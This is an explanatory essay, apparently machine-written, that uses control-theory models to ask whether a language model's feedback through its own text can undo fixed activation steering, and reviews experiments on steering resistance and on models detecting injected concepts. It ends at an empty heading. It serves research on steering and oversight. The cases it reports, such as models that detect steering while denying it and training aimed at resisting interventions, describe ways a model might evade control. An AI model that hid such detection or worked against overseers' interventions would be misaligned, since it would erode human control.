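# Why feedback through generated text can undo fixed steering of a language model, and how adaptive steering might work

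## How a language model writes text and what steering changes

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations as it runs, without changing the weights or the prompt. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, list refusals, invented facts and flattery among the behaviours that researchers have changed this way. Usually, an experimenter chooses one vector and one strength before the model starts writing and keeps both the same until it stops.

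Fixed steering doesn't change as the model writes, but the model's input does. The model writes a small piece of text, then takes that piece in as input before writing the next. If steering sends the text off course, the model also responds to the wrong words, and its response might bring the text back. How plausible this is depends on what the model computes between one word and the next.

### From one token to the next

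Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of the word "cat". A tokenizer replaces the word with a number, say 1777. The model looks that number up in a table and finds a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the Llama 2 model that Braun studied. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in that model), each of which changes it based on the tokens that came before. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If it picks number 1998, "sleeps", it adds that token to the text and runs the model again with "sleeps" as the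 newest input. Generating text this way, one token at a time with each new token added to the input, is called autoregressive generation.

The vector that travels up through the layers for each token is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any height is the sum of the token's first vector and everything that the layers below have contributed. Each layer does this in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, they are:

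h_mid = h + attention(h, streams of earlier tokens)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

The MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, which is why a vector added at a middle layer can still affect the output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information to clear space in the stream, by writing the negative of what they read.

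Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. The model computes a query from the newest token's stream, and a key and a value from each earlier token's stream. The better an earlier token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the output. Specifically, the output is a weighted average of the values, with each weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query, k is the key and d is the number of entries in the key.

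### Two memories that carry a push forward

Once the model has computed a token's key and value, they do not change, so the model stores them in the key-value cache and reuses them at every later step. By the two-hundredth token, the model therefore has two records of the first 199: the tokens themselves and their stored keys and values at every layer. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the cache as a place to steer in its own right.

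The tokens retain less information about steering than the keys and values do. Token number 1998, "sleeps", leads to the same starting vector whether or not steering influenced the model's choice. The model computes keys and values from the residual stream, so steering that changes the stream changes them too.

The two records also enter the model at different layers. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector at layer 20. This changes the stream from there upward, and with it the keys and values of the layers above. The layers below use only token vectors and lower-layer keys and values, which the added vector doesn't directly change, so they process a steered text exactly as they would process the same text typed by a person. If steering has produced a mistake, information about it reaches these lower layers only through the words.

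*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) isolates the effect of the key-value memory by comparing two runs that have written the same text so far. Huang and Liu asked the model Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and without intervention it answered 17. They then raised the activity of a single neuron just before the answer, which amounts to adding a small vector to the residual stream, and removed the edit before the model processed its first digit. Both runs wrote "1", but the unedited run continued with 7 and the edited run with 5. When Huang and Liu swapped the stored keys and values that the edit had changed, each run reproduced the other's continuation exactly. The prompt made a change more likely because 17 and 15 were nearly tied, and this was the only case among 199 measured conditions in which an edit changed the leading answer. The experiment therefore shows that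 an edit can change later text through the key-value memory, but not how often this happens.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, more strongly. They applied a vector for a concept such as "love" or "death" only while the model computed keys and values for a fixed opening exchange. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Without the document, the probabilities were 0.2% and 0.3%. The stored keys and values carried a trace of the vector, but it affected the output only in some contexts.

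The effects of ordinary steering carry forward through both the stored keys and values and the generated text. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only a short span beginning at the last token of the prompt, sometimes just that token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, even on the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. Brief steering can have a lasting effect because later tokens attend to the altered keys and values, or because the altered words become context, and the result is compatible with either explanation. The difference matters a good deal for self-correction, because an obvious digression in the text gives the model a reason to change course, while the keys and values behind it may still make the model more likely to continue the digression.

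### Making a steering vector and adding it

The operation itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer for one token, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The term "steering vector" dates from 2022 and had a narrower meaning at first. Subramani (2026), who coined it, describes in the retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space* searching for a vector that would make an unchanged model reproduce one particular sentence word for word. The same early work also subtracted the average vector for negative restaurant reviews from the average for positive ones, and used the difference to flip the sentiment of new sentences.

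That subtraction is still the commonest recipe:

v = (mean of h over examples that show the behaviour) − (mean of h over examples that do not)

In Braun's version, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. One copy of it ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient one. Braun runs both through the model, records the stream at layer 13 where the letters differ, subtracts the patient recording from the impatient one, and averages the differences over 250 such pairs. What the two copies share, such as the topic and the layout, largely cancels. In a good case, the average is a direction for impatience.

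The other common source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the residual stream as a short list of active features. In the notation of *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, it has two halves:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)

SAE(h) = zW_dec + b_dec

The first half encodes the stream h as a much longer list z, and the function σ makes nearly every entry of z zero. The second half rebuilds h from z. Each entry of z is a latent, and row j of the matrix W_dec is latent j's direction in the residual stream. Steering with latent j means using that row as v. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) published SAEs that expand a stream of 2,048 numbers into about 32,000 latents and keep only the 50 or 100 most active for any token.

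Someone then has to find the right latent. One way is to compare each latent's average activity on texts that have the property with its average activity on texts that lack it. Another is to give a language model the texts that activate a latent most strongly and ask it to describe the latent. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, a model kept switching to Chinese while answering an English question. The team ranked the latents by their activity on the bad answer, found one for Chinese text, and stopped the switching by steering against that latent during generation. A steering vector can also combine several latents. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) adds their directions and rescales the sum to length one.

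An SAE supplies thousands of ready-made directions, including ones unrelated to the prompt. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used such unrelated directions. For example, they boosted a latent for culinary terms while asking the model how to organise a closet. Steering like this produces obvious errors. They gave the name endogenous steering resistance to a model's recovery from off-topic steering while the steering continues.

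Experimenters usually add v at a single layer near the middle of the model, so that later layers can incorporate it into coherent text. They differ more over which tokens to steer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer every token of the prompt, while Braun and McKenzie and colleagues steer every token the model generates. Only steering during generation continues as the model processes its own output, so only it can meet resistance from that output and outlast it. But Belitsky and colleagues point out that each addition also affects later layers and later tokens, where the next addition builds on its effect, and that small changes can compound into "oversteering".

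### Why the strength needs calibration

Weak steering has no visible effect, and strong steering ruins the text. In an example from Subramani, adding the positive-sentiment vector to "the desserts were very bland" left the sentence unchanged at strengths 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 changed it to "the desserts were very tasty". Steering in the opposite direction left "the taste is excellent!" unchanged at low strengths, then turned it into a sentence about bitterness, and at the highest strength produced "taste is bitter taste is bitter".

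Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out why, first in a simplified model and then in tests on eleven real ones. As α grows, most words tied to the target concept become more likely, peak, and then become less likely as a few words come to dominate. Damage to general prediction starts slowly, growing roughly with α² near zero, so doubling a small α about quadruples the damage. When α is very large, the output stops depending on the prompt, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before scoring the vocabulary. Once αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, only the direction of v remains after rescaling.

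A model steered so strongly that it can't respond to the question also can't respond to its own mistakes, because the text it has written is part of its input. Self-correction can therefore happen only when steering is strong enough to cause mistakes but weak enough that the model still responds to its input. Consistent with this, McKenzie and colleagues find self-correction only at intermediate strengths.

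That middle range differs from model to model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the average length of the residual stream at the steered layer is about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A unit vector at strength 10 is therefore less than 1% of the stream's length in the Qwen model and more than a quarter of it in the Llama model. The range also differs between latents in the same model, so McKenzie and colleagues calibrated each latent separately. They had a second language model grade the answers from 0 to 100 and searched for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30, compared with about 90 for unsteered answers. Most steered answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so the average doesn't describe a typical answer.

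### Open and closed loops

A heated room illustrates the control engineering terms for this situation. A thermostat set to 20 °C measures the temperature and turns a radiator up or down to keep the room at that value, called the setpoint. This is closed-loop control, which measures the result and adjusts the next action. Now suppose someone adds a fan heater on a fixed setting. The fan heater is open loop because it gives out the same heat at any room temperature. It is also a disturbance, an outside influence on the system the thermostat controls. The thermostat turns the radiator down and the room stays at about 20 °C, so the person who wanted it warmer may think the fan heater is broken.

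A constant αv is like the fan heater, and the model's own generation might act as the thermostat, with something like "an answer to the question asked" as the setpoint. The model's output does come back as input, but nothing in the architecture ensures that the model's response to its own text opposes the push. A paragraph about cooking can instead make another paragraph about cooking more likely. Some thermostats also only narrow the gap between the room's temperature and the setpoint. Closing that gap against a constant push takes corrections that build up for as long as the error lasts, which engineers call integral action. Can the model's own loop undo a constant αv, and if so, completely or only in part?

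## When a feedback loop cancels a constant push

Disturbance rejection is control engineers' term for holding a value steady against outside influences. How much of a constant push a controller can reject depends on how it calculates its correction and on whether the loop is stable, meaning that it settles instead of swinging ever more widely or running away. Nobody designed a language model's text loop as a controller, so it is a hypothesis that any of this applies to steering, but the textbook cases show what to look for.

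### Proportional and integral action

Suppose the thermostat uses proportional action, turning the radiator down in proportion to how far the room is above 20 °C. The radiator has to stay turned down to offset the fan heater, but it stays down only while the room is above 20 °C. If the room returned to exactly 20 °C, the correction would be zero and the fan heater would warm the room again. The temperature therefore settles a little above 20 °C, and this gap is called the steady-state error.

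Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, show that proportional action shrinks the error by a factor of 1 + k_p P(0), where k_p is the gain, the number that multiplies the error, and P(0) is how far the uncontrolled system eventually moves for each unit of constant input. In their example, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Higher gains also make the system oscillate more, and at a gain of 8 it becomes unstable.

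Integral action adds a term to the controller's output that grows with the sum of past errors. Åström and Murray prove that it leaves no error if the system settles, meaning that the error and the controller's output both stop changing. If the error settled at anything other than zero, the sum would keep changing and so would the output, which contradicts the assumption that the system has settled. The proof also works for nonlinear systems, but it doesn't show that a system will settle.

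A small example shows both kinds of action. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't describe measurements of any model. Let x(t) be how far the text is off topic at step t, with 0 meaning fully on topic, and let d be the push from steering:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1d − kx(t)

The term 0.9x(t) makes a digression persist while fading by a tenth at each step, and k sets the size of the correction. When x stops changing, its value is

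x* = 0.1d / (0.1 + k)

With d = 1 and no correction (k = 0), x settles at 1. With k = 0.3 it settles at 0.25, so the loop removes three quarters of the effect. A negative k means that off-topic text leads to more off-topic text. With k = −0.05, x settles at 2, twice as far off topic as with no feedback, and with k = −0.1 it keeps rising by 0.1 at every step. If k is above 1.9, each correction overshoots so far that the swings in x grow. Just below that limit, x still settles at about 0.05, so no proportional correction can fully cancel the push.

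Now keep k at 0.3 and also subtract 0.1S(t), where S(t) is the sum of x over all earlier steps:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1d − 0.3x(t) − 0.1S(t)

Starting from zero, x climbs to 0.19 at step 3, falls below zero at step 11, dips to −0.03 and settles at 0. By then S equals 1, so 0.1S exactly offsets 0.1d. The correction continues with no error present because the sum keeps its value. x needs 19 steps to stay within 0.01 of its final value, compared with 7 under proportional action alone. The textbook *Feedback Control of Computing Systems* describes this slower response as a general drawback of integral control. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves that the same contrast holds when the experimenter uses feedback to set the steering strength in a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over repeated passes.

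### The internal model principle

The sum S can cancel a constant push because S stays constant when the error is zero. The internal model principle, which goes back to Wonham and Francis's *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976), generalises this. To reject a type of disturbance exactly and robustly, the loop must contain a model of the process that generates it. Rejection is robust if it survives changes in the controlled system, a condition that *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) includes in its definition of the problem. The model can be anything in the controller that has the same dynamics as the process, such as a quantity that holds its value for a constant, or an oscillator with the same frequency for a sine wave. *Event Disturbance Rejection* (Cecconi, Bin and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the linear case, a suitable model and a stable loop are together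 also sufficient for this kind of rejection.

Robustness matters because a controller without an integrator could also cancel a push by subtracting exactly the right amount from the start. Åström and Murray point out that this requires precise knowledge of the system. A language model would have to detect the steering vector and accurately estimate how much the vector changes its text.

A feedback loop that cancels a constant push may not cancel a changing one. Suppose the push in the example varies smoothly between 1 and −1, repeating every 20 steps. With proportional action alone, x swings by 0.21 on either side of zero. Adding integral action increases the swing to 0.33, slightly more than the 0.32 with no correction. This happens because the integral's running sum lags behind the push, so it often corrects for a push that has already reversed.

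Even in fixed steering, where the experimenter adds a constant vector αv, the effect on the text may vary. A vector for culinary terms might do little in the middle of a set phrase and a lot at the start of a new sentence, where many continuations are plausible. So even a model with a true integrator might keep going off topic for short stretches.

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, notes that the formal versions of the principle in the control literature cover only specialised settings, such as linear systems and certain smooth nonlinear ones. They don't obviously cover a language model that draws words at random. The principle is therefore a reason to doubt that a model cancels steering exactly, but it doesn't prove that a model can't.

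### What would play each part in a language model

A controller needs a sensor, a setpoint, a way to apply its correction and, for integral action, a memory. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a system built around GPT-4 in which separate components fill these roles. An error detector is the sensor, a program that writes repair instructions is the controller, and an error-free answer is the implicit setpoint. During ordinary generation, a single network would have to fill all these roles.

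The setpoint would come from the prompt. If steering begins only when the model starts writing, it leaves the prompt's stored keys and values unchanged, so the model has an unaltered record of the question throughout. The sensor would be whatever part of the model compares recent text with that record. The correction would be a shift in the next-token probabilities towards words that return to the question, and the memory would be the text so far and its keys and values.

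Earlier text is known to influence later text. The conjecture is that the model computes something like a single measure of how far off topic it is, corrects more strongly as this measure grows, and adds up past errors.

The sensor is the part of the feedback loop most open to doubt. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on forecasting time series with language models, calls autoregressive forecasting open loop even though each prediction returns as input. Nothing compares the predictions with true values, so small early errors can grow. When a model answers a question, however, the text alone can reveal an error. For example, a reader can tell that a paragraph about cooking doesn't answer a question about closets. But the model may not use this information.

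Steering can also distort the sensor. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and its thermometer reads two degrees too low, integral action will hold the room at 22 °C, because it removes only the error that the thermometer measures. Similarly, a vector for culinary terms might make cooking seem more relevant to the question than it is. If the steered model's estimate of x were 0.2 too low, a perfect integrator would hold x at 0.2, so some steering can remain even with integral action. The vector doesn't directly affect the layers below the steered one, but any correction still has to pass through the layers above it.

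These terms describe how the model might resist the push. Methods such as PID Steering use them to design the push. An experimenter who adds a feedback controller may create a system with two controllers, the model's and the experimenter's, that have opposed setpoints.

### Does context add up errors or average them?

Whether the model's loop could completely cancel a constant push depends largely on its memory. Suppose S in the example is a leaky sum, which loses a tenth of its value at each step before the newest x is added. Then x settles at 0.07 instead of 0. If S loses half its value at each step, x settles at 0.17. If it loses a hundredth, x settles at just under 0.01, so a slow leak works almost as well as an integrator. If S is the plain average of past errors, it acts only as a delayed form of proportional action, adding 0.1 to k, and x settles at 0.2.

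The way attention works suggests that a model averages its mistakes rather than counting them. Attention weights sum to one, so ten identical mistakes and a hundred produce the same average. More mistakes can still take weight away from the prompt. If the prompt has 50 tokens and all tokens match the query equally well, 10 off-topic tokens get 17% of the weight, 50 get half and 200 get 80%. The effect grows quickly at first and then levels off. This arithmetic for one attention step doesn't settle how a whole model behaves, because a model combines many such averages over many layers and could perhaps count its mistakes.

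Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how context and steering combine. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example questions with answers in keeping with a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and steered the model towards or away from the persona at various strengths. Then they measured the probability that its next yes-or-no answer would fit. With N examples and steering strength α, their formula is

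log odds of the persona = aα + b + γN^p

Here a, b and γ are fitted constants, and the power p is between 0 and 1. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Steering shifts the log odds by a fixed amount regardless of context length, while the evidence from examples keeps growing, but ever more slowly. Enough examples can therefore outweigh any constant push, at least where the formula holds. At very large steering strengths, the formula breaks down and the answers drift towards chance. If p were 0.5, doubling the amount the examples have to outweigh would quadruple the number of examples needed.

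This growth falls between an average (p = 0) and an integrator (p = 1). In the scalar example, a memory that discounted the sum of errors in the same way with p = 0.5 would leave x at about 0.05 after 100 steps and 0.025 after 400. The error would keep shrinking toward zero, but very slowly.

However, the persona examples pose a serious problem for reading this as self-correction, because they made the persona more likely as the model continued the pattern. Similarly, a paragraph about cooking would make more cooking likely, so the growing context would strengthen the push. An integrator opposes the error it has accumulated, whereas context evidence favours whichever kind of text is already there, on topic or off, and so works more like a switch with two resting positions. That would fit the split between on-topic and derailed answers reported by McKenzie and colleagues, although differences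 between latents and prompts could also produce it. Bigelow and colleagues supplied the examples themselves and scored single answers, so they did not test how a steered model responds to its own digressions.

It also matters where the accumulation happens. The lecture notes *Integral action* point out that some physical systems integrate by nature, such as a mass whose position responds to force, so a loop around them has integral action without a designed integrator. This cancels a constant disturbance added to the output. Steering instead enters before the text accumulates, like a steady wind blowing on the mass. Replacing 0.9 in the original equation with 1 makes x itself accumulate. With k = 0.3 and no separate sum, x then settles at 0.33, which is worse than before. To cancel the steering, the model would need a growing record of its errors that feeds into the correction, not just a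 growing text.

Integral action can arise without a component built to add up the error. Åström and Murray describe early controllers that fed a smoothed copy of their output back into that output. The feedback exactly offset the fading of the smoothed signal, which produced an integrator. They also note that interacting hormones can produce integral action in the body. Generated text's influence can fade, and the text can also reinforce itself. But the reinforcement would have to offset the fading exactly, and there is no evidence here that training produces that balance.

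The fact that a model's errors level off doesn't show that any feedback is at work. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, while the user's new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. At each turn they measured the divergence D between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. D fluctuated around a level above zero instead of growing without limit. They fitted the change in D from one turn to the next as a + bD, and took the negative values of b as evidence of a restoring force.

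For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders of the rules, b was −1.05 and the fit explained 49% of the variance. If each turn's D were an independent random draw around a fixed mean, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, so b would be −1 and the fit would explain 50% of the variance. The measurements are therefore what one would expect if drift at one turn had no effect on the next. With reminders, the fitted b for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.44, which would mean oscillations that grow without limit, so the linear model describes that case poorly. To detect feedback, an experimenter has to change the error and see whether the next output responds.

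### Correcting only once the error is noticeable

The corrections described so far are gradual. But a model either writes a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" or it doesn't, which suggests a feedback loop that makes no correction until the error passes a threshold.

A threshold makes sense when corrections can do harm. The system that Wu and colleagues built acts only when it estimates an error's severity at above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With this threshold, it answers 79.8% of their reasoning tasks correctly. Accuracy falls to 77.5% at a threshold of 0.2, where the system makes unnecessary corrections, and to 75.9% at 0.5, where it misses real errors. The system borrows explicitly from control theory but works without integral action, since the size of its correction depends on the latest error and not on a sum of past ones.

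A gradual build-up of evidence could also produce a threshold. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies how language models learn graph structure from examples, uses a formula much like that of Bigelow and colleagues. The model initially gives a hypothesis a low probability, evidence for it builds up more and more slowly, and the probability eventually rises sharply. More complex hypotheses need more evidence. If "this text has gone off topic" were such a hypothesis, a model might write several bad sentences before restarting, and a subtle digression might last longer than an obvious one.

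We can add a threshold to the scalar example by replacing the gradual correction with a reset of x to zero on the step after it reaches 0.5. A push of d = 0.4 never triggers a reset, so x settles at 0.4 and the push has its full effect. A push of d = 1 takes x past the threshold at step 7. After the reset, x climbs again, and this cycle repeats for as long as the push lasts. Over a full cycle, x averages 0.29. The stronger push therefore leaves a smaller average error than the weaker one, which can't happen under proportional action.

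Cecconi and colleagues found a related effect in simulated neurons, which fire only when their input is strong enough. When the controller's internal model didn't quite match the disturbance, the output no longer fell to zero, but it stayed too small to count as a spike. Similarly, a steered answer could stay slightly biased toward cooking without digressing enough to trigger a restart.

### What each loop predicts

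The table lists what an experimenter should see with each kind of loop, assuming a constant push, an undistorted sensor and enough room for the correction to work. The numbers come from the scalar example, where a step could be a token or a sentence, so only the patterns carry over to a language model.

| | Proportional | Integral | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that remains | A fixed fraction of the push's effect (0.25) | None | Full effect of a weak push; repeated rises and resets under a strong one |
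| Timing | Correction begins with the first error and levels off early | Error peaks early and then fades slowly, perhaps with an overshoot | Nothing visible, then an abrupt correction |
| Push twice as strong | Remaining error doubles (0.5) | Peak doubles (0.37), final error still zero | Correction comes sooner (step 3 instead of step 7) |
| Push stops | Error fades to zero | Text swings the opposite way (to −0.19) before settling | Leftover error fades without a restart |

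Strong steering complicates all of these predictions. Real controllers have limits, and a radiator that is already off can't offset a larger fan heater. If the correction in the example could never exceed 0.1 per step, a push of d = 3 would hold x at 2 even with integral action. The sum of errors would keep growing, which engineers call windup. In Åström and Murray's simulation of a car's cruise control on a hill too steep for the engine, the sum builds up while the throttle is fully open, and the car then overshoots its set speed. A very strongly steered model also stops responding to its own text, so any of the three loops should fail at high strengths, and a failure there doesn't distinguish between them.

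Low steering strengths are more informative, but only with a suitable measure. McKenzie and colleagues count a new attempt only when the text contains explicit language about starting over. This measure suits a threshold loop, but a proportional or integral loop could pull the text back through word choice alone, leaving no restart to count. We would therefore expect no restarts under weak steering from any of the three loops, and only a score for how far each part of the answer is off topic could distinguish them.

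Answer length matters for the same reason. In the integral example, the errors add up to 1 however long the text is, so the average error is 0.05 over 20 steps and 0.005 over 200. Under proportional action, the average stays near 0.25. A single score for a short answer could therefore miss integral action that a longer answer would reveal. Stopping the steering partway through would be an even clearer test. If the model had built up a correction, its text should then briefly avoid the steered topic more than an unsteered answer would.

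## Recovery from steering measured in Llama and Gemma models

The main evidence that a model can return to the question under constant steering comes from a 2026 ICML paper by McKenzie and colleagues. They gave five models 38 "explain how" requests, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation, and steered every answer towards an unrelated topic. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five, visibly recovered in 3.8% of its answers. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, did so in fewer than 1%.

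### How the experiment counts a recovery

For each answer, McKenzie and colleagues picked an SAE latent at random from those that passed two filters. The first filter removed the 100 latents most active in unsteered answers to the same request, so that the steered topic would be irrelevant. The second removed latents with abstract labels, because models rarely treat abstract steering as abnormal. A latent for Hawaiian tourism itineraries would pass this second filter, but one for turning down a request diplomatically would not. They then steered every generated token with the chosen latent, at a strength calibrated so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

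The grader, Claude 4.5 Haiku, counted a new attempt only when the answer explicitly restarted, with a phrase such as "let me try again". It scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the steered topic. The multi-attempt rate is the share of answers with at least one restart, and the ESR rate is the share in which the last attempt scores higher than the first.

Because of the filters, these rates apply to the kind of steering that is easiest to spot. Researchers more often want to steer towards traits like honesty or caution, which are more like the latents that the second filter removed.

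### How often Llama-3.3-70B recovers

In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards lists of human body positions. The model first wrote that the method depends on the position of the body. It gave instructions to stand with feet together, lean forward and count how many times you feel a "zap", then moved on to a sitting position. Next it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised and gave a mostly sensible explanation based on counting outcomes. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

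The second attempt lost marks partly for a stray mention of Snell's law, which describes how light bends. McKenzie and colleagues treat this as a leftover effect of the steering. If they are right, it may reflect general disruption more than a pull towards the steered topic, since optics has nothing to do with body positions.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered answers, and about half of those restarts improved the score. None of the smaller models restarted in more than 1.2% of answers. Gemma-2-2B restarted five times in 4,948 answers, too few to judge how well its corrections work.

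Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers, so the requests alone don't prompt restarts. But this control can't show whether the models respond to the steering itself or to the bad text it causes, because the unsteered answers averaged 90.9 out of 100 and contained little to correct. In a later experiment in the same paper, off-topic text was enough to trigger a restart without any steering.

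The table compares the rates for Llama-3.3-70B under different conditions.

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Answers that improve (ESR rate) | Share of restarts that improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original 38 requests | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| SAE latents, 20 new requests | 9.6% | 5.0% | 52% |
| Vectors made from Wikipedia titles | 5.4% | 3.6% | 67% |
| Same strength for every latent, best level | 2.7% | 1.0% | 37% |
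| Original requests plus a self-monitoring instruction | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

McKenzie and colleagues used Wikipedia vectors to test whether recovery is specific to SAE directions. They ran 200 random article titles through the model, recorded the residual stream at the steering layer and subtracted the mean to get one arbitrary direction per title. The ESR rate with these vectors was 3.6%, almost the same as the original, but it rests on only 10 of 278 answers (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 6.5%). The rate was similar in 239 answers to the new requests, which covered subjects such as biology and economics.

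The choice of grader doesn't seem to matter much either. Four other language models regraded 1,000 answers and agreed with each other and with Claude 4.5 Haiku at least 90% of the time on whether an answer contained a restart. All five graders ranked Llama-3.3-70B first.

The effect is real, but it undoes very little of the steering. Steering lowered the average first-attempt score by more than 60 points. Even if 3.8% of answers had improved from 0 to 100, the average would have risen by only 3.8 points.

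Some of that improvement could also be luck, because a restart gives the model a second try. First attempts averaged 26.3, about what we would see if 29% of them stayed on topic and scored 90 while the rest scored zero. A model that restarted only after failures, and then did no better than on a fresh steered attempt, would improve 29% of the time, well below the actual 51%. This comparison is rough because the ESR rate counts any rise in score, even a few points.

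### Recovery peaks at intermediate strength

McKenzie and colleagues also tested ten steering strengths, from three standard deviations below the calibrated threshold to three above. The standard deviation measures how much the threshold varies between latents. Restarts and successful recoveries both peaked at about 0.3 standard deviations below the threshold.

This fits the middle range in which a model makes mistakes but still responds to its input. However, with about 226 answers per level, the peak restart rate of 2.7% represents only six answers, and the peak ESR rate of 1.0% only two.

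The figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the share of restarts that improve the answer reached 83% at one standard deviation below the threshold. An 83% share requires at least five improvements in six restarts, and five answers in 226 would be an ESR rate of 2.2%, more than double the reported peak. The published curves may involve smoothing or uneven samples. The sweep supports a rise and fall in recovery but doesn't locate the peak precisely.

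The averaged curve also doesn't show much about any single latent. At each level, the experimenters used the same strength for every latent, which was too much for some and too little for others. They say this is why even the best level produced fewer restarts than the main experiment, where each latent had its own strength. For a given latent, the model may recover over a much narrower range of strengths than the averaged curve suggests.

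### More restarts without better corrections

An instruction in the prompt made restarts far more common. McKenzie and colleagues tried six versions, including "Don't get distracted!" and one that named the steered latent and told the model to ignore it. The most effective version, which told the model to stop and "get back on track" if it noticed itself going off-topic, raised the restart rate of Llama-3.3-70B from 7.4% to 31.7% and its ESR rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts improved the answer, with or without the instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same instruction raised the ESR rate from 0.4% to 2.2%.

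First-attempt scores hardly changed, but if the instruction had strengthened a gradual correction, the first attempts should have stayed closer to the topic. The instruction seems to have lowered the threshold for starting over. Part of the increase in restarts could come from the model being more likely to write phrases like "wait", and the unsteered control doesn't rule this out because it used the requests without the instruction. However, if the instruction had produced only restarts that didn't improve the answer, the success rate would have fallen, and it barely moved.

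The model may have the information it needs despite the low rate without the instruction. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of an injected concept in their steered model's middle layers, even when its output was a denial that anyone had injected one. The last few layers weakened the signal before it reached the output.

However, a model may detect steering without recovering from it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1, a newer model, detected an injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, before the concept had visibly affected its text. The experiment asked the model only to report the injection, not to overcome it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report steering and found that this made them no better at resisting it. On PopQA, a set of factual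 questions, the models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering than before training.

McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar split when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to correct itself. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers in which an assistant goes off topic, admits the mistake and starts again. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions turns into an account of Roman aqueducts before returning to common denominators. They trained the model only on the part from the admission onwards, so it didn't practise going off topic. They mixed these examples with normal answers in nine proportions, from 10% to 90%, and recalibrated the steering strength for each resulting model.

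Models trained on more self-correction examples restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. On McKenzie and colleagues' project page, the ESR rate rises from 0.4% to 18.3%, and the whole increase came from more restarts. They also write there that the trained model learned how to recover successfully, which contradicts the results in their paper.

The paper offers two explanations. The model may have learned to write the words of a correction without learning to correct its mistakes, or continued steering may limit how good any second attempt can be. The experimenters didn't steer the model during training, so the training examples can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

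In a small experiment described in *steer-full_3b*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, JacoDuToit (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B while injecting steering vectors and rewarded it for reproducing its own unsteered answers. With vectors not used in training, correct answers rose from 14% to 66% at strength 0.8 and from 0% to 26% at strength 1.2. At strength 1.6, which was higher than any used in training, they rose only from 0% to 4%.

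At moderate strengths, a constant push doesn't set a fixed limit on how well a model can answer. But the experiment used only one small model, and the unsteered check covered just 17 questions. JacoDuToit also measured correct answers rather than restarts. Training might have taught the later layers to cancel the vector directly, in which case the improvement would involve no feedback through the generated text.

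### What the restart count leaves out

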